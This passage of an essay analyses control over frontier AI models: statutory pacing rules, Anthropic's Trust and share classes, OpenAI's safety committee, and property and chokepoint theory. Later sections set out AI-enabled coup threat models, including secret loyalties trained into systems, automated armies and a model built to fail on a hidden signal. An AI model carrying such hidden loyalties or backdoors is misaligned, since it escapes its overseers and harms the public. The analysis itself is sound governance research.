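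The proposed law would limit self-improvement by making a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, which Amodei says could lengthen. A waiting period is weaker than a block because, if officials do nothing, the company can go ahead when the period ends.

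### Objections to a statutory block

In August, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had attacked the idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences (Fortune, 2026). He predicted long queues for approval and a handicap against China, which would not adopt the same limits. Congress could shorten the queues by letting a model proceed if the agency missed a deadline, though an overworked agency would then approve some models by default. The point about China is harder to answer. Amodei himself opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But the United States had no such regulator in June, and American customers still lost a leading model for almost three weeks, and some turned to Chinese models.

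In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's September essay by asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI made a similar point to Axios in June, saying that the referee has to be separate from the players. The November proposal partly meets this objection by leaving the decisions to a public agency. But a leading company would still have drafted the rules, and it could benefit if the agency stopped competitors as they were catching up. This conflict of interest is a reason for Congress to set the thresholds independently, but not a reason to have none.

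Others think Amodei asks for too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Anthropic's 14 days amount to slowing down to 85. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while the proposed legal wait would add 12 to 18 months, although companies could continue their research with older models in the meantime. His criticism therefore applies more strongly to what Anthropic has done than to the law it wants.

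A blocking power could also become a way to punish companies. Just Security reports that some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic in June, because the Department of War had already designated the company a supply chain risk. If a law stated the grounds for blocking, judges could check a decision against them. RUSI contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, whose published articles set out when officials may demand documents and evaluate a model. But a new American law would restrain the Commerce Department only if Congress also limited the department's export powers. Otherwise the department could still send another letter, and developers would face two bodies with the power to block.

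The proposal also faces its own veto players. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. On the day Amodei published his outline, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh notes that they gave the government no role in enforcing them. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects pressure for strict rules. However, the president can veto such rules unless two-thirds of each house vote to override him, and his administration says it prefers light regulation.

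On the scale from 0 to 10, such a president resembles the council at 3, which allows nothing stricter than 4, however strict a law the legislature wants. He may not accept even a 4, because the administration can already stop a model by letter, and a law with published grounds and procedures would take away some of its discretion. States can pass their own laws in the meantime, as California, New York and Illinois have done. Tsebelis expected officials and judges to make more of the rules themselves when legislators can't agree, and the Commerce Department has begun to do so.

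## Golden shares, purpose trusts and special voting rights

In June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's models by sending the company a letter. A government, a trust or a group of founders can also hold power inside a company, through a share that carries special rights and little or no claim on the profits. These rights may be a veto over specified actions, the right to appoint directors, or a majority of the votes. Such shares are possible because a company's charter can give votes and profits to different people.

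The size of a stake is a poor guide to its holder's power. In August 2025 the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel and promised to vote with its board on most matters. Two months earlier, the government accepted a single share in U.S. Steel that gives it no part of the profits but lets the president block the company from closing a mill.

### A veto over listed acts

A golden share gives its holder a veto over actions listed in the company's charter. The British government created many of them in the 1980s to prevent unwelcome takeovers of the state-owned companies it was selling. The holder can decline to use the veto. In 1989 the government gave up its golden share in the carmaker Jaguar more than a year before it was due to expire, and Ford bought the company.

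Courts can strike down a golden share. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against Britain's share in BAA, which ran Heathrow airport, because it restricted investment from other EU countries. A year earlier the Court had accepted Belgium's special rights in two energy companies. The Belgian minister had to object within a strict deadline and on stated grounds, and the companies could challenge the decision in court.

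The U.S. Steel share came out of Nippon Steel's $14.9 billion takeover in June 2025. President Biden had blocked the deal on national security grounds, and President Trump allowed it once the companies had signed a security agreement and granted the share. Without the consent of Trump or someone he names, U.S. Steel may not:

- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name or move its legal home abroad;
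- cut or delay the investments it promised;
- move production or jobs out of the United States;
- close or idle its mills before agreed dates, apart from ordinary temporary stoppages;
- take certain decisions about acquisitions, pay and foreign raw materials.

The government can also appoint one independent director. When Trump leaves office, the Treasury and Commerce departments take over the veto.

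The administration used the share within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told about 800 workers at Granite City, Illinois, that their plant would stop processing steel slabs, though the company would keep paying them. According to the Wall Street Journal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the chief executive that Trump would use his rights to prevent this, and the company reversed its decision without a formal veto. No one settled whether a plant that keeps its whole workforce but processes nothing counts as idle, so in practice the holder of the share decided what the list meant.

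The government learned of that plan easily because U.S. Steel had announced it to hundreds of people, but a developer can finish training a model without anyone outside the company knowing. If the licensing ministry in the timber example wanted a golden share in the developer, it would have to list the release of any model above a stated level of capability among the decisions it can veto, and demand the test results before each release. Even then, the share would bind only the developer. The customs service already has its copy of the model and could keep using it to inspect timber, whatever the ministry decided as a shareholder.

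### China's 1 percent stakes

China calls its golden shares "special management shares". The Communist Party announced trials in media companies in 2013, and funds linked to the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, later bought 1 percent stakes in subsidiaries of large technology firms. In 2020 one fund paid about 10.7 million yuan for its stake in a subsidiary of Weibo, a social media company, and got a seat on the three-member board and a veto over some content decisions. In 2021 another fund took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. An Alibaba subsidiary sold a similar stake in January 2023.

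The Chinese government can't run a company with one of three board seats, and it hardly needs a golden share to stop an AI model. Its rules already require public chatbots that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment, and regulators can order app stores to remove an app. Its director mainly adds early knowledge, because he sees the board's papers and can object while a product is still being planned. Formal vetoes rarely, if ever, become public, perhaps because managers who expect a refusal ask beforehand.

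The fund's legal right covers only the subsidiary. ByteDance has said that the stake gives the fund no say over TikTok outside China, and the fund could use the share against a particular model only if the subsidiary developed or ran it. The state's informal influence over the parent company may well go further than this legal right.

### The Trust's four directors

An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can sue a trustee that neglects their interests. A purpose trust serves an aim instead of beneficiaries. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia put 2 percent of the company's shares, carrying all the votes, into a purpose trust and gave the other 98 percent to a non-profit organisation.

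Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust that holds a single Class T share in the company. The share lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, but the Trust has no claim on profits. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the October filing for its share sale, the Trust exists to help ensure that the company strikes this balance responsibly. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

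The Trust acquired this power in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account of its design, describes a right to elect one of five directors, rising to three as time passed or the company raised more money. By Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026, the Trust could elect four of seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that one of the four choices needs additional approval. The Trust can therefore fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority.

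*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter in force six weeks before the listing, found that the chief executive broke ties on the board. If that rule survived the listing and the fourth seat were empty, the Trust's three directors could vote against the other three and lose to the casting vote of the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Four of the five positions were filled at the listing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, identifies the four trustees as the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. None is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz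 thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for safety.

The trustees can't order anyone to stop a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives them no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. To stop one, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected, who would then have to outvote the rest of the board and instruct the executives. Because a board can dismiss a chief executive who refuses, the power to choose directors is much stronger than a list of vetoes if its holder is willing to use it.

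The charter that loops examined required Anthropic to warn the Trust before certain acts, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are better placed than the trustees to hear about a dangerous model in time. At the time of the filing, its two members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust appointed Narasimhan, and loops infers that it appointed Liddell too.

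### Half the votes in one share

Anthropic's founders hold the only Class F share through their company, Founder LLC. The share has no claim on profits but always carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including mergers that need shareholders' approval and the election of the three directors the Trust doesn't choose.

The Class F share's number of votes adjusts to keep its percentage constant. If the ordinary Class A shares had 1,000 votes between them, the Class F share would have 1,004, which is 50.1 percent of 2,004. If Anthropic sold another 1,000 Class A shares, the Class F share would have 2,008 votes. New investors therefore can't dilute the founders' majority, however much stock they buy. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside holders, have Class N shares, which ordinarily carry no vote.

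The seven founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would reduce their combined stake to about 2 percent but leave them with the same 50.1 percent of the vote.

Founder LLC decides by majority, so any four of its seven members can direct the share, as Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, so those holders in effect decide. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three remain, two could control it.

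Shareholders don't vote on model releases, so a majority of shareholder votes is a clumsy way to stop one. The founders' direct power over Claude comes mostly from their jobs. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. The Class F share protects them from outside shareholders, which is its purpose according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. It doesn't protect them from the Trust, whose directors could in principle remove a founder from an executive post.

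### Who can remove the Trust

Much of the argument over whether the Trust matters is about how easily it could be abolished. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The Trust's designers called this a "failsafe" for investors, and set the required majority to rise over time as the technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* that Anthropic hadn't shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

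*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes two ways to override the Trust in a later charter. One required 85 percent of the votes, so anyone with slightly more than 15 percent could have blocked it. The other required 75 percent of the founders' voting shares, half of the preferred shares from an early funding round and 75 percent of the other voting preferred shares. The pre-listing charter that loops read contained no such override, and allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the Trust agreed. Loops presumed that shareholders could still dissolve the Trust under the unpublished trust agreement.

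The October filing moved the balance towards insiders, since on Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Anthropic employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a traditional defence against hostile takeovers.

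This change weakens an argument made for the Trust in June. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who is sceptical of such arrangements, preferred Anthropic's to OpenAI's because investors had a "kill switch". He told Fortune that trustees who could be removed would push the company in a certain direction but not too far (Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Since the listing, ordinary shareholders have been unable to outvote the founders in a general vote. If Mowshowitz is right, the executives the Trust is supposed to oversee are now among the people best able to use the kill switch.

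Employees are the remaining check on the founders in that arrangement, and they may not be a strong one. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. Anthropic's employees might judge a dispute differently, but they would be choosing between trustees most of them had never met and founders they worked for, and much of their wealth would be in the company's shares.

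### OpenAI's Foundation and its committee

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The Foundation also received about 26 percent of the equity, but its right to appoint directors doesn't depend on that stake. Its Safety and Security Committee has a veto over safety decisions.

This veto applies to models more directly than anything in Anthropic's share structure. Under OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chairman at the time of the restructuring was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he had the right to attend the company's board meetings and see its safety information. Kolter told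 the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request a delay until OpenAI met certain conditions, but he declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release.

The committee's independence is harder to judge. Fried argues that Altman selected the current board, and points out that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. So most of the people whose support the committee would need in a dispute are also responsible for the company's business. Fried thinks the directors are no more constrained than the board that dismissed Altman, though he doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon.

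The attorneys general make the arrangement harder to undo, because OpenAI would need their agreement to change what it promised them. If OpenAI's structure put off investors in a public share sale, Fried wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask for changes. The attorneys general could refuse, which is an outside check that Anthropic's Trust seems to lack. But they are elected politicians or depend on politicians' support, and their successors may care less about AI.

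### Whether the holder can stop a model

The table applies the same test to each right. U.S. Steel does not make AI models, so its row shows what a similar list would do at an AI company.

| Holder | Can it stop a particular model? | How fast? | What does it know? | Who could undo the right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president, through the golden share | No, unless the list named releases | Weeks at most at Granite City | What the company announces or must report | The government, by giving it up |
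| Chinese state fund | Only if its veto covers the decision and the subsidiary | Before a board decision | Board papers | In practice, the state |
| Anthropic's Trust | Only through the directors it elects | Quickly if they agree, slowly if it must replace them | Notice of some acts; directors know more | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Founder LLC | Not directly by voting, though founders can as executives | Slowly by vote, at once as executives | Nearly everything, as executives | It ends when too few founders remain |
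| OpenAI's committee | Yes, before release | At once, if it hears in time | Safety information and board discussions | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree |

A right to appoint directors can be slow to use. One of Anthropic's directors resigned in May 2026, and loops reported in early October that the Trust still hadn't filled the seat. Trustees who needed to appoint a new director to stop a release would have to move much faster. They would do better to choose directors in advance who were prepared to stop one.

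All of these rights give their holders power over a company, and over a model only if the company can still control it. Holders can't use them to stop the Department of War's copies of Claude or recall published weights, so a share-based veto works best when it is used to block a decision while the developer has the only copy of the model.

### Protecting a mission and protecting insiders

Anthropic justifies the Trust by arguing that some decisions will have consequences far beyond the company. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), it said it wanted directors with the right incentives to balance the public's interests against stockholders' when making those decisions. A board that depends on shareholders may find it hard to postpone a profitable model, especially if a competitor is about to release one. According to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), the founders' letter to new investors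 says Anthropic may move more slowly for safety even if that puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Investors who dislike this can sell their shares but can't vote the founders out.

Such arrangements don't seem to deter investors. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter finding that technology companies that went public with more than one class of stock since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not have caused the difference, since founders with a very promising company can demand more votes.

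The same protection entrenches insiders. Four founders can control Anthropic's general vote while owning far less than half of the company, and the trustees pick their own successors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, object that self-appointed people at OpenAI and Anthropic decide how much of other people's profit to sacrifice. Anthropic's exemption from some stock exchange rules also allows its president, Daniela Amodei, to sit on the committee that the trustees must notify of their choice before appointing a new trustee. This lets her object before an appointment is final, though she cannot veto it.

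Fried and Reiter also object that guardians can damage the cause they were meant to serve. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts, lawsuits and sales of Unilever shares by state pension funds followed. The next year Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the opposite of what the board wanted.

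Fried reads OpenAI's 2023 crisis the same way. Altman came back, the safety-focused directors lost their seats, and prominent safety researchers later left. The two cases are good evidence that a legal right to override a company's owners or managers is weak when staff, customers or the parent company can work around it. They are less convincing evidence about cost. Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion in the months after the ice cream announcement, but investors also reacted badly to its failed bid for a large consumer health business in January 2022.

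Gioino counts only three companies that have let guardians of a mission override investors. That count depends on a narrow definition, since foundations have controlled large European companies for decades. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 percent of the capital and 77 percent of the votes in the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. In October 2025 it forced out the chairman and six other independent directors because it thought the board had reacted too slowly to a changing market. The dispute was about business rather than a charitable mission, but it shows that a holder with a minority of the capital can replace a board and keep the company running.

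A right is harder to assess when nobody has visibly used it. Anthropic's Trust may never have opposed the company's management, or its directors may have changed decisions privately before they came to a vote. The public could see the golden share work at Granite City only because U.S. Steel had announced its plan before abandoning it. The Trust could remove some of the uncertainty by reporting each year how often its directors had delayed or changed a release, without naming the models.

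## Which form of command becomes political power

Political power is the ability to make other people do what they would otherwise not do. Anthropic's Trust might stop a model without exercising that power over anyone outside the company. The hardest test of political power is whether it extends to state officials.

Someone with command over an AI system can gain political power by withholding the model from people who need it or by using it against people who don't want it to run. A landlord who switches off the customs service's servers puts pressure on the service but not on a smuggler, who benefits from the shutdown. An officer who tells the model to pick every container from one shipping line for inspection puts pressure on that line, even if it has never used AI. There are reasonable arguments that each of the four kinds of command matters most, and also that the state matters most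 because it may be able to take any of them away.

### Title as delegated sovereignty

The philosopher Morris Cohen (1927), in *Property and Sovereignty*, argued that ownership is itself a form of government. His argument has four steps.

1. A property right is a relation between an owner and other people, not between an owner and a thing.
2. Its essence is the right to exclude those people, which the state enforces.
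3. Anyone who needs the thing must therefore get the owner's consent, and the owner can set conditions.
4. So an owner of things that others need can make them serve, with the state's force behind the demand.

In Cohen's biblical example, Laban alone could decide who got his daughters and cattle, so Jacob had to work for him to get them. Cohen concluded that "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings", imperium being the Roman word for a ruler's authority. He didn't consider this an argument against property, since people need some form of government, but he thought large owners should have public duties to match their power.

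The law professor Robert Hale described how this works in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). The law forbids people to eat someone else's bag of peanuts, and the owner can lift the ban for five cents. The same law lets a factory owner demand a day of disagreeable work, because a person without land, tools or money has no other lawful way to eat. Hale called both transactions coercion, and insisted that the word implied no blame. They differ in how bad it is to refuse. A company that can change AI suppliers in an afternoon can refuse a supplier's terms as easily as the peanut buyer can, while a hospital that would need a year to replace the model in its records system is closer to the factory worker's position.

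The economist Friedrich Hayek would have called only the hospital's case coercion. *Hayek's Conception of Freedom* quotes his rule that a supplier's conditions aren't coercion unless the service is crucial to the customer's existence or to what the customer most values. *Property and Sovereignty: How to Tell the Difference* objects more broadly that an owner and a sovereign both tell others what to do, but within different scopes. For example, a developer can forbid a ministry to use its model, but it can't tax the ministry or draft its staff.

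Legal ownership of weights also depends heavily on the state's help. In *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, Thomas Merrill replies to Cohen that the relation between property and sovereignty varies with the audience, and that owners want a lot of help from the state against strangers. The law gives a developer very little help against strangers who download leaked weights.

The state can presumably take back power it has delegated, but Cohen's own evidence suggests that courts can stop it. The US Supreme Court had recently struck down a minimum wage law in the name of property and free contract, which gave owners power over the legislature as well as over their workers. Legal title can bind officials in this way only where judges are willing to side with an owner against them.

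### Custody while the courts deliberate

The case for custody starts from the fact that courts are slow. While judges decide who should have a data centre, whoever occupies it can keep using it, and the winner may get worn chips and a model that competitors have overtaken. Cohen carefully distinguished property from possession, but he thought the law should protect a possessor until someone shows a better claim, because people make plans based on who holds what.

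The D.C. Circuit agreed to expedite Anthropic's case over its supply chain designation, heard argument on 19 May 2026 and ruled on 25 September, more than six months after the designation arrived. If open models trail the best closed ones by about three months, a case of that length can outlast the lead that made control of a model valuable.

But the delay in Washington helped the Department of War because the designation stayed in force while the judges considered it, which had little to do with custody. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the parallel designation within weeks, and after that, delay in that case helped Anthropic. Delay helps whichever side prefers the interim arrangement, and a custodian prefers it only if it can use what it holds. A landlord who has encrypted disks but no key can't use the model, though he can keep it off for as long as the lawsuit lasts, which helps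 him bargain.

### The operator and the replacement

The case that the operator holds political power is that a model affects nobody until it does something, and only the operator decides what it does. Owners, custodians and veto holders can prevent a result, but to produce one, they must direct the model themselves or persuade the operator to do it. Hale's account of workers supports this argument. He wrote that owners have the law behind them, but workers can exert what he called counter-coercion by withholding their labour, an actual power that the law neither created nor destroyed.

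Hale's own measure weakens the case, because it bases a person's bargaining power on how much output would fall if the marginal worker replaced them. Suppose the customs model saves $10 million a year. If the officer who writes its prompts resigns and the savings fall to $9.9 million under her successor, she can't expect more than $100,000 for staying. Egypt found replacements for the Suez pilots, and a prompt in plain language is much easier to learn than piloting ships through the canal.

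This measure applies only to power that comes from withholding the model. An operator who uses the model against other people can be easy to replace and still have power, as long as he acts before anyone replaces him. An official who has a model search a city's private messages overnight will still know the results if the minister dismisses him the next morning. The operator thesis is strongest for acts of this kind, which nobody can undo.

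### Chokepoints

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a government can get power from networks it didn't build. Payments, data and supply chains tend to pass through a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect where many others already have. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

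Applied to AI, the case for the blocker has four premises:

1. many people depend on a few suppliers;
2. the blocker has authority over those suppliers;
3. it has laws and agencies capable of using that authority;
4. people who lose access can't find a substitute in time.

The need for capable institutions explains the difference between Farrell and Newman's two main cases. The United States and its allies could both watch and block traffic on SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. On the internet, American agencies collected enormous amounts of information from American companies but had no legal authority to make those companies cut off other states. The European Union had potential leverage over SWIFT, but its financial regulators were too fragmented to use it unless every member state agreed.

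The export directive of June 2026 satisfied all four premises. The Commerce Department had an established procedure for such letters, Anthropic and a few cloud companies could carry out the order, and many customers' work stopped before they could switch. Anthropic promised the government early access to its future models to get the controls lifted. Someone who holds a veto can get people to act, as well as to stop, by demanding something in return for consent. This is how the holder gains political power, and why a veto over a popular model is worth much more than one over an obscure model.

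A chokepoint also loses value with use. When the United States excluded the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its supply chains, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Farrell and Newman cite the political scientist Daniel Drezner's view that the greater danger is that American allies, who already control some hubs and could credibly build others, will defect. The European calls for home-grown AI after the June shutdown were an early sign of this. Farrell and Newman give oil as an example of a market with too many suppliers to have a single point of control. AI will become more like oil if open-weight models stay close behind the best closed ones.

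### The state's consent

The last thesis makes the other four secondary.

1. Title has force because courts recognise it.
2. A custodian keeps a building only while the police stay outside.
3. Operators and private blockers live somewhere, and the authorities there can fine or imprison them.
4. The state can therefore reassign every kind of command, so everyone else holds theirs by its consent.

Cohen points out that American prohibition wiped out many millions of dollars of property in breweries and distilleries, and that governments have abolished slavery, noblemen's tax exemptions and their right to hunt over other people's land. He denies that justice always requires compensation.

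But a state consists of people and offices that can disagree. Anthropic couldn't give the Department of War orders, but it got Lin's court, another part of the state, to restrain the department. This objection is much weaker in a country whose judges obey the president.

### Officials who depend on the system

Officials may also be unable to use their power over a company because they need its model. In February 2026, Claude was the only frontier AI system known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Peter Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*. Brianna Rosen (2026) of Oxford University notes that the Pentagon was reportedly relying extensively on Claude in the war with Iran even as it announced that it would stop using Anthropic's products. On the day the Pentagon's ultimatum expired, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*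 asked whether a state is truly sovereign if a company can limit its use of a decisive military technology.

The department kept using Claude even though it called the software a risk to national security, but it didn't accept Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic didn't drop them. The department did force its contractors to keep Claude out of their work for it. People who depend on a model are vulnerable only to someone who can take it away from them. The department's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic little power, partly because the company couldn't switch off the copies already deployed, and partly because OpenAI was ready to replace it.

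A company that hosts the models a government uses would have more leverage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how political power could pass to such a company without anyone planning it, as officials come to rely on advanced AI for critical operations. A finance ministry that wanted to nationalise the company might rely on its model to prepare the budget, check tax returns and defend the ministry's network. The ministry would still have the legal right to proceed, but it would have to manage without those services for the following month.

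Other researchers have studied deliberate seizures of power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, identify three dangers:

- leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them;
- the head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that others then deploy;
- a few insiders could have exclusive access to superhuman skill in areas such as weapons development, persuasion and hacking.

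*AI-enabled coups* names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the most likely plotters. It starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders. Each of those people can refuse. That power to refuse, Hale's counter-coercion, protects citizens from their own government as well as workers from their employers, and it would disappear if machines did the work.

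Automated armies are a serious problem for the thesis that only the state's consent counts. A government can reassign title or seize a building because people carry out its orders. An automated army would obey whoever had operational control of it, or whoever had trained a hidden loyalty into it, so the state's consent would mean that person's consent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that such an army would be an attractive target for a foreign enemy's hackers, because a successful attack would give the attacker control of the army instead of just disabling it.

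No government has automated its forces nearly this far, so the argument is about what to avoid building. But part of the danger is closer. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an online essay, argues that models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos reduce the number of people needed to cause serious political disruption. Ruling is much harder than causing disruption, though. A group that blacked out a capital for a night would still need thousands of people to obey it the next day, unless machines had already replaced them.

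### Counting who is pivotal

In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a way to measure each member's power in a group that needs several members' agreement to act. The measure uses every order in which the members could agree, one at a time. In each order, exactly one member is pivotal, meaning that the group can act once that member has agreed but couldn't before. A member's Shapley–Shubik value is the share of orders in which that member is pivotal.

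Suppose that running a model requires the agreement of a key holder, K, an operator, O, and whoever controls the only suitable site, S. The three can agree in six orders. All three are necessary, so the last to agree is pivotal, and each is last in two of the six orders. Each therefore has a value of 2/6, or 1/3.

Now suppose there are two interchangeable sites, A and B, and the model needs only one of them. The four members can agree in 24 orders. Site A is pivotal only if K and O have agreed before it and B hasn't, which happens in two orders, K-O-A-B and O-K-A-B. Its value is therefore 2/24, or 1/12, and so is B's. K and O have identical roles, so they split the other 20 orders equally, and each has a value of 10/24, or 5/12.

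With *n* interchangeable sites, some site is pivotal only when K and O both come before all of them. The chance of that is 2/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), which falls quickly as *n* grows.

| Sites | Key holder | Operator | Each site | All sites together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 9/20 | 9/20 | 1/30 | 1/10 |
| 10 | 65/132 | 65/132 | 1/660 | 1/66 |

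Adding a second landlord reduces the first one's power by three-quarters, and most of that lost power goes to the key holder and the operator. If the two landlords agree to accept or refuse together, they count as a single site again, and their combined share doubles from 1/6 to 1/3.

The same arithmetic supports Davidson and colleagues' recommendation that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Tsiporah Fried worries that if a military had many suppliers, an operation that satisfied one company's policy could violate another's. This would be a problem if the operation needed every company's model. If any one of the models would do, each additional supplier weakens the others' vetoes, provided the suppliers don't all refuse the same things.

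### Speed, secrecy, credibility and force

If the licensing ministry must also approve the model and there is only one site, four consents are necessary and the index assigns each holder a value of 1/4. That makes the ministry exactly as powerful as the landlord, which is plainly wrong. The index measures how often a consent is decisive and leaves out most of what makes a refusal effective.

These values don't account for speed. A landlord can cut the power in a minute, but withholding the key has no effect on a running model until it next reloads. If there is only one site and permissions don't expire, the key holder's value drops to zero once the model starts, while the operator's and the landlord's rise to 1/2 each.

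Secrecy matters because the calculation requires a complete list of the people whose agreement is necessary. A developer who trained a model to fail on a hidden signal has a veto that others don't know to include. The customs service might bargain for months with its landlord and its ministry without knowing that the developer could stop the inspections.

A threat to refuse service also has to be credible. SpaceX could cut off Anthropic, but it would probably lose a large part of its own revenue until it found another tenant. Hale's question about the cost of replacement therefore applies to both sides. The landlord near the port can demand at most what it would cost the customs service to move, and the service needn't believe his threat if an empty hall would cost him more.

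Finally, the ministry can send the police. If the landlord refuses his consent, the police can switch the machines on anyway, and a judge can jail a key holder until she hands over the key. Force works better on people and buildings than on files, so a key holder in another country may be safe from it. If the government cannot reach her, it again holds only one of several consents, as the index describes.

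### Three combinations

The kinds of command usually come in combinations, and some combinations give their holders much more power than others.

| Arrangement | Who can compel whom | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| The state has custody and a company operates | The state can stop the work; the company can refuse to do it | The state learns to operate the model, or the company finds other machines |
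| A company has everything except a veto, which the state holds | The state can make the company stop, and can charge for permission to resume | A court voids the order, or officials come to need the model more than the company needs their permission |
| One actor has all four | The actor can compel anyone who needs the model or fears it | A rival with a comparable model, a revolt by staff or suppliers, outside force, or disobedience by the AI |

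When a government owns the data centre and a company's engineers run the model, each can block the other's plans, so the advantage goes to whichever can wait longer. That may be the company, if it loses only a month's fees while a tax office can't process returns. As in the obsolescing bargain, the government's position improves as its own staff learn to run the model. Citizens may not notice much difference if the government then dismisses the company. Hale observed that moving control of a factory from its owner to public officials changes who exercises the constraint but not how much of it there is.

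When the state holds only a veto, the arrangement resembles Anthropic's position in June 2026, when the state prevailed. That could change if the ministry with the veto ran its own work on the company's hosted model. Halting the model would then halt the ministry's work, so officials would hesitate to do it. The company might also be able to read what officials typed, which would give it a private version of the panopticon effect. It could learn of a planned shutdown, for example, when staff used its model to draft the order. A ministry can avoid both problems fairly cheaply by keeping a second supplier and running its most sensitive work on its own machines.

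Courts protect the company less if the state's objection concerns the model's design. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that the Department of War "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

A single actor with all four kinds of command has no partner who can refuse to cooperate. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three routes to this position: plotters take over an existing automated army, a private group builds its own, or an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on his office. The elected leader needs the least force, because he already has the legal authority to issue orders and needs to replace only the people who might disobey.

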